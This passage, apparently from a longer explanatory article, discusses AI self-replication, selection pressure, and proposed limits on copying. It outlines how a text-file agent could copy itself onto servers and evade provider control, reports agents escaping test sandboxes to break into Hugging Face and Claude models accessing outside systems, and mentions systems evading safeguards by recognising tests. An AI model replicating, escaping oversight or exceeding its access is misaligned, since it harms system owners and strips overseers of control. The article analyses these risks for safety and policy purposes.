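People or their tools make the copies in all these lineages. In early 2026, OpenClaw agents became popular, and these could copy themselves far more easily than a large model can. OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model use a person's computer, accounts and internet connection. One OpenClaw agent differs from another mainly in its text files, which take up about 50 kilobytes. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company that charges for its use.

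According to a 2026 argument on an AI safety forum, such an agent could reproduce without moving any weights. It would get access to a server, install the free software, copy its text files and start the new agent. Current models can already do the technical steps. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, uploading the files would take about 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 hours for the open model in Palisade's experiments.

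It can be harmless for an AI agent to copy itself. For example, its owner might ask it to set up a copy on a cloud server using the owner's account. Copying becomes dangerous if the agent keeps doing it while nobody is paying attention, or if it moves to a server its owner doesn't control.

Such agents could also evolve more easily than the tiny models in Hintze's experiments, because an agent usually still works after someone rewrites a sentence of its instructions. An agent can edit its own notes, add material from another agent's files and pass the result on to its copies. Versions better at finding money and servers would become more common.

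AI agents that copy themselves depend on several companies that could stop them. The model's provider can refuse their requests, the hosting company can shut down their servers, and a payment company can block their accounts. Each copy also has to cover its costs. If an agent spends $5 a day on a language model and $1 on a server, a thousand copies need $6,000 a day. Free hosting or fraud could pay for some of this, but probably not for a large population for long. An agent could avoid the provider's control by switching to an open model, but it would then need someone to run that model or enough hardware to run it itself.

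The likely harms are fraud, spam and wasted computing power, much like those of computer viruses. Viruses can be persistent. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, but it was spreading again within a year.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of an AI agent spreading over several generations without permission. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a single agent on a rented server looks much like any other program that uses a language model. It is stronger evidence against large-scale spread, which would leave unpaid bills and heavy traffic for providers to notice.

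### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents can enter other people's systems in large numbers without reproducing. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

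No agent is publicly known to have reproduced. OpenAI launched the agents, and the group grew because more of them found a message board that the others were using.

The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. Tampering could have had lasting effects, because developers who built on an altered model might have passed the change on to thousands of derived models.

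Anthropic has described four comparable incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, but each instance worked alone and pursued only its assigned task.

### Competition for chips and electricity

AI already uses resources that people want for other purposes, but companies buy those resources and decide how to use them. Hintze writes that competition for chips and energy has "arguably" begun, and cites a July 2026 article by Kusters and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte. The article is about memory chips, so it supports the claim about chips better than the claim about energy.

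Kusters and colleagues report that the cost of memory for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, with a fourfold increase expected over the whole year. Manufacturers are investing in more capacity, but the new supply is not due until 2029 or 2030. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that chipmakers may be able to meet only 60% of demand by 2027.

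The shortage also affects people who never use AI. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* predicts that sales of personal computers and smartphones will fall in 2026 because of memory prices. Someone who delays buying a laptop for this reason has lost out to a company that wanted the memory for a data centre. The outlook estimates that chips for generative AI will bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026, although there are fewer than 20 million of them, compared with about a trillion chips of all kinds sold in 2025. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to serve AI companies first.

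The effect on electricity is harder to judge. According to Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), data centres use about 1.5% of the world's supply, and only part of that is for AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that their consumption will rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or roughly 14% a year. AI facilities are growing faster. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Their owners can afford to outbid many other buyers, since five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

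Data centres can use a small share of the world's electricity but a large share of one region's. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centres in poorer countries compete directly with homes, farms and clinics for power and water. It reports that India's 271 data centres used about 150 billion litres of water in 2024. This averages only about 0.3 litres per person per day across the country, but the water use could matter a lot in a dry district with several data centres.

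The paper also points out that 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Most of them had none before the AI boom, so the number illustrates how much people could lose if power were diverted, but it is not evidence that AI has diverted any. To measure the competition directly, researchers would need to know how much data centres raise household bills or delay new grid connections.

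These shortages can also favour models that need less memory, since a developer can run more instances of them on the same chips. But the shortages do not put AI at the Malthusian limit as long as owners decide how many instances to run.

### Who makes the copies

AI systems now meet all three conditions for selection, mostly because of people's choices. Developers create variation when they train new models, as does anyone who modifies an open one. Descendants inherit weights, text files or habits learned from another model's output. Some models leave far more copies than others because customers pay for them, users defend them or other developers build on them.

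There is less evidence about which inherited traits cause these differences. GPT-4o's conversational style helped keep it in ChatGPT for an extra six months but may not have given it more descendants. Open models inherit a great deal and vary widely in how many offspring they have, but their family trees do not establish which traits made some more successful.

In Müller and colleagues' terms, this is still closer to breeding than to an ecosystem. No known population of AI systems in general use meets the three conditions without people choosing which copies to make or keep. Agents made of text files could be the first to do so, because they can already change and copy their own files. For now, they run on servers and models that people pay for and can switch off.

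## Proposed limits on copying and competition

People still make or approve nearly all copies of AI systems, so they could limit copying. Each of the main proposals would remove one of the conditions for dangerous selection: variation, inheritance, an advantage for systems that harm people, or the lack of anyone able to stop those systems. Most of the proposals would work badly if a few developers or countries refused to take part.

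### Better motives and an artificial conscience

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* proposes remedies at three levels: the objectives developers train AI systems to pursue, controls inside each system, and institutions that govern many systems. The first two would reduce the number of selfish variants that arise.

Good objectives are hard to write. Hendrycks gives the example of a program that played a boat-racing game by circling past the same three targets, because it had learned that this scored more points than finishing the race. Even a sound moral theory could be harmful if a powerful system took it to an extreme. He therefore suggests a "moral parliament", in which the system simulates a negotiation between delegates for different moral theories. Theories that people think are more likely to be true get more delegates. Delegates who want to replace humans with happier digital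 minds might then have to compromise and accept making humans happy instead.

Training can only reward behaviour that developers observe. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught.

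Hendrycks's second remedy, an artificial conscience, is meant to work even when nobody is watching. It is a separate module that checks each action an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Researchers have built simple versions. But the Aevol experiments suggest that keeping the conscience separate is a weakness. The digital organisms in those experiments kept genes that helped others but reduced their own fitness only where those genes overlapped with ones they needed to live. Anyone who modifies an open model could remove a separate module without damaging the rest, and the modified model would be slightly cheaper to run.

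Developers would have to apply both remedies themselves, and those who refused would save money. Hendrycks expects every safeguard to have holes and recommends using several. Suppose three independent safeguards each remove 40% of selfish variants per period. Together they remove 78%, enough to stop any trait that multiplies growth by less than about 4.6. But a trait that let variants evade all three, such as the ability to recognise tests, could spread even if it gave them almost no other advantage.

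### AI systems that police each other

As a third, institutional remedy, Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would cooperate, with human help, against any system that tried to seize power. This would make selfish behaviour less advantageous and give people a way to stop systems that had already escaped.

Hendrycks points out that the group of AI systems would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined. It could also fail against a weaker one if defence were much easier than attack. The members might also collude against people. To prevent this, Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on human wellbeing to work properly, but he expects that they would eventually evolve to escape this dependence.

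He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. Aviation regulators often learned from crashes, whereas he wants AI rules in place before a disaster. Enforcement would also be harder, because a regulator can ground an aircraft but can't recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

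### Permits for making copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AI systems whose interests matter morally. If such minds had the same rights as people and could copy themselves freely, they would soon overwhelm any welfare system. Suppose a government pays 10 million people $50 a day each. If 990 million digital minds qualify for equal shares of the same budget, everyone gets 50 cents a day, which is too little to feed a person, though it might keep a digital mind running.

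Shulman and Bostrom argue that societies would restrict births if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They mention requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might also have to share their vote with their copies.

A bond would stop people creating copies they couldn't support, but it wouldn't stop wages from falling. In the earlier bookkeeping example, all 100 copies earn enough to cover their running costs, so their owners would get their bonds back. A quota of 25 permits would hold the wage at $2 an hour. But an unlicensed copy would then earn $2 for every dollar it cost to run, which would create a strong incentive to cheat. If another country allowed unlimited copying, its bookkeepers could serve customers over the internet and push the wage back to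 $1, unless the first country blocked them.

Such limits would violate reproductive liberty if applied to people as they are now. Shulman and Bostrom think the limits may be acceptable for digital minds if we would accept them for humans who could reproduce as easily. Hanson argues against strict control in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*. He writes that keeping digital minds servile "looks a lot like slavery", and that people who want to limit all reproduction seem willing to accept cultural drift whatever the consequences. By drift he means changes in a culture that selection no longer corrects. The slavery objection is stronger against controlling what digital minds want than against a quota, which would leave existing minds free to live as they liked.

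Shulman and Bostrom also consider how to divide resources. If digital minds made the world enormously richer, people might find 0.01% of all resources at least 90% as good as all of them. The hard part would be making such an agreement last once digital minds greatly outnumbered people. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. That would work only if those values survived copying and redesign, and if nobody created a larger population without them.

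### Showing buyers what they are buying

Greater transparency would remove the advantage of hidden self-promotion. Ely and Szentes note that prices in ordinary markets can lead even very selfish producers to use resources efficiently. In their model, the same can be true of AI systems, but only if buyers see the software perfectly.

A government could require sellers to report how much of an agent's computing and spending goes to its own upkeep and promotion. Auditors could verify these reports and check that customers received the version they had tested. This would need less policing than a copying quota, because buyers could assume the worst about any seller who refused to disclose.

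But buyers would mainly avoid systems that cost them money. If an agent made its owner richer by harming other people, full disclosure might increase demand for it. Ely and Szentes also consider perfect transparency unrealistic. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model transparent, because nobody can yet reliably predict behaviour from billions of numbers.

### Rewarding systems that help people

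Lo and Zhao recommend directing resources, repairs and further deployment to AI systems that benefit people. Disclosure might help customers identify these systems, but the proposal also requires customers to reward them. Helpful systems would then no longer be at a disadvantage in the competition to spread. Lo and Zhao base this claim on a mathematical model.

Customers, hospitals and public agencies would all have to reward helpful systems, and the policy could fail even if many of them did. Suppose that after the shared failure in the earlier example, some people restore only helpful instances while others restore any system without checking. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection does not favour any help if fewer than about 53% of people check. A government could fund the checks through taxes, but companies in other countries could still support systems that failed them.

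Lo and Zhao also argue that rewards should be in place before people lose direct control over copying. If rewards start 50 cycles too late, helpful systems could already have undergone the 92% relative decline in the earlier example. With a 1% advantage per cycle from then on, they would need about 260 cycles to recover, or roughly five human generations in the model.

### Enlarging agent populations slowly

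Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing, which means enlarging groups of agents gradually to keep populations below the threshold at which they could grow out of control. Developers would also do "ecological red teaming", in which testers measure, in a controlled environment, how a group's success at breaking into systems or copying itself changes with its size, how many more agents each success could support, and how fast defenders could remove the agents.

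The threshold comes from a theory that nobody has tested on self-copying agents. Crawley and Tanaka cite one experiment in which success at reproducing software kept rising with the number of agents, up to 1,024. This result supports testing large groups but doesn't show that a dangerous threshold exists.

The measurements could require thousands of attempts. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed in 10% of joint attempts. By their formula, 32 agents would succeed in about 12%. A standard statistical test would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to detect that difference reliably. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, because the success rate would rise to 18%, but pacing is supposed to avoid sixteenfold jumps.

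Developers would do the pacing themselves, repeat it for each new model and share the results with outside overseers. A developer can limit the agents on its own servers, but not those that other people run from open weights. If one careless developer's agents multiplied, they could attack everyone's computers, including those of developers who had kept their own populations small.

### Keeping copies exact

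Developers could also try to remove variation by keeping copies exact, which stopped evolution in Hintze's experiments. As Lo and Zhao note, selection can't produce a missing type unless new variants appear. If every model in use were fairly helpful, exact copying would at least prevent anything worse from evolving.

Some of the technology is available. A computer can compare a model's file with an approved original and block it from running if they differ. The version history of Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 plan to let only approved software run on the company's machines. For agents, the rule would also have to cover prompts, notes and other text files that copies inherit.

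Allowing only exact copies, with no notes passed between them, would make agents much less adaptable. In Anthropic's tests, small models became much better at setting up copies when they could read notes from earlier ones. Agents doing useful work would lose similar improvements if they couldn't pass notes on. Exact copies also share every flaw. Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on one variety of potato, which they grew from pieces of earlier potatoes, and a single disease destroyed much of the crop. Similarly, one security flaw could expose every copy of a model, or one fault could stop them all.

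A compromise would be to keep copies exact between releases and have people approve each new version. Variation would then appear only in new versions, which people could test before release, as in animal breeding. But companies that let their agents change continually might improve faster and take customers from those that waited for approval. Only hardware owners and governments could enforce the rule against such companies, and neither could easily inspect every private computer.

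### Agreeing to end the competition

Most of these proposals fail if someone refuses to comply, so some writers want an agreement strong enough to end the competition. Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". The strongest form of such an agreement would create a singleton, a single authority at the highest level.

Hendrycks cites nuclear treaties as evidence that rival countries can agree to limit a danger, and credits the treaties with stopping several countries from building nuclear weapons. Nine countries have such weapons anyway. A few holdouts might weaken an agreement on AI more than they weaken nuclear treaties, because a small population of self-copying systems could grow and spread into countries that had banned them.

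The authority would need to know who owned large amounts of compute, inspect what ran on it and shut down violators. Those powers could also help a government suppress its opponents. Hendrycks himself warns that a repressive regime could use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument is another reason for caution, because AI systems bred by a single authority would serve whatever that authority wanted.

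A narrower agreement would carry less of this risk. Countries could ban self-copying outside human control and limit the largest agent populations, while companies continued to compete on price and quality. Inspectors could start with the makers of advanced chips, since there are very few. The agreement would leave market pressures in place and do little about small models on household devices. It would therefore do more to keep AI from escaping human control than to stop people from gradually handing control over.

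### What developers have promised

The leading developers used to give self-replication more prominence in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated early signs of it as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a broader checkpoint for autonomous work. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 had a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and run extra copies of itself on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, placed a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" in the highest risk level. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research topics that had no thresholds of their own.

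All three developers dropped or downgraded these thresholds within about six months. Over a similar period, the AI Security Institute's tests showed models getting much better at the steps involved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that can automate research. A model that copied itself without permission could still matter under the misalignment threshold, which calls for a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The policy also calls for protection against theft of model weights. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed this July version as the latest.

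Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to its version history, and the biggest change concerns competition. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

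This is some evidence for Hendrycks's claim that competition limits what careful developers will do. It is weaker evidence that competition has already made Anthropic's models less safe, because according to the policy, the situation it describes has not yet arisen. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety case, using similar standards across countries.

Even a strict framework would not cover the self-copying systems that Anthropic's own researchers expect to appear first. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with only 9 billion weights could get a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. They note that a self-copying program could download its weights again from a public website. Such websites could block these downloads, but copies of popular models would remain available elsewhere.

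### What the law covers

No major law in force appears to ban AI self-replication as such. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming it, in introductory text that lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of those models to assess and reduce such systemic risks, but it does not set a limit on copying.

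California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. One such risk is a model evading its developer's control in a way that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Self-copying could be part of such an event, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a model that spread without doing that much harm.

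A Chinese national standards committee published a safety framework in September 2024 that names self-replication as a possible future risk, along with AI acquiring outside resources and trying to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are non-binding guidance. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had proposed a stricter rule, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

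Computer crime laws already apply to people who release programs that break into other people's machines. In 1990 a US court convicted Robert Morris for releasing a self-copying program that had disrupted thousands of computers, although he said he had not meant to cause damage. Such laws may deter people from releasing self-copying AI systems. They are much less useful when nobody can trace the person responsible, and a conviction would not remove the copies.
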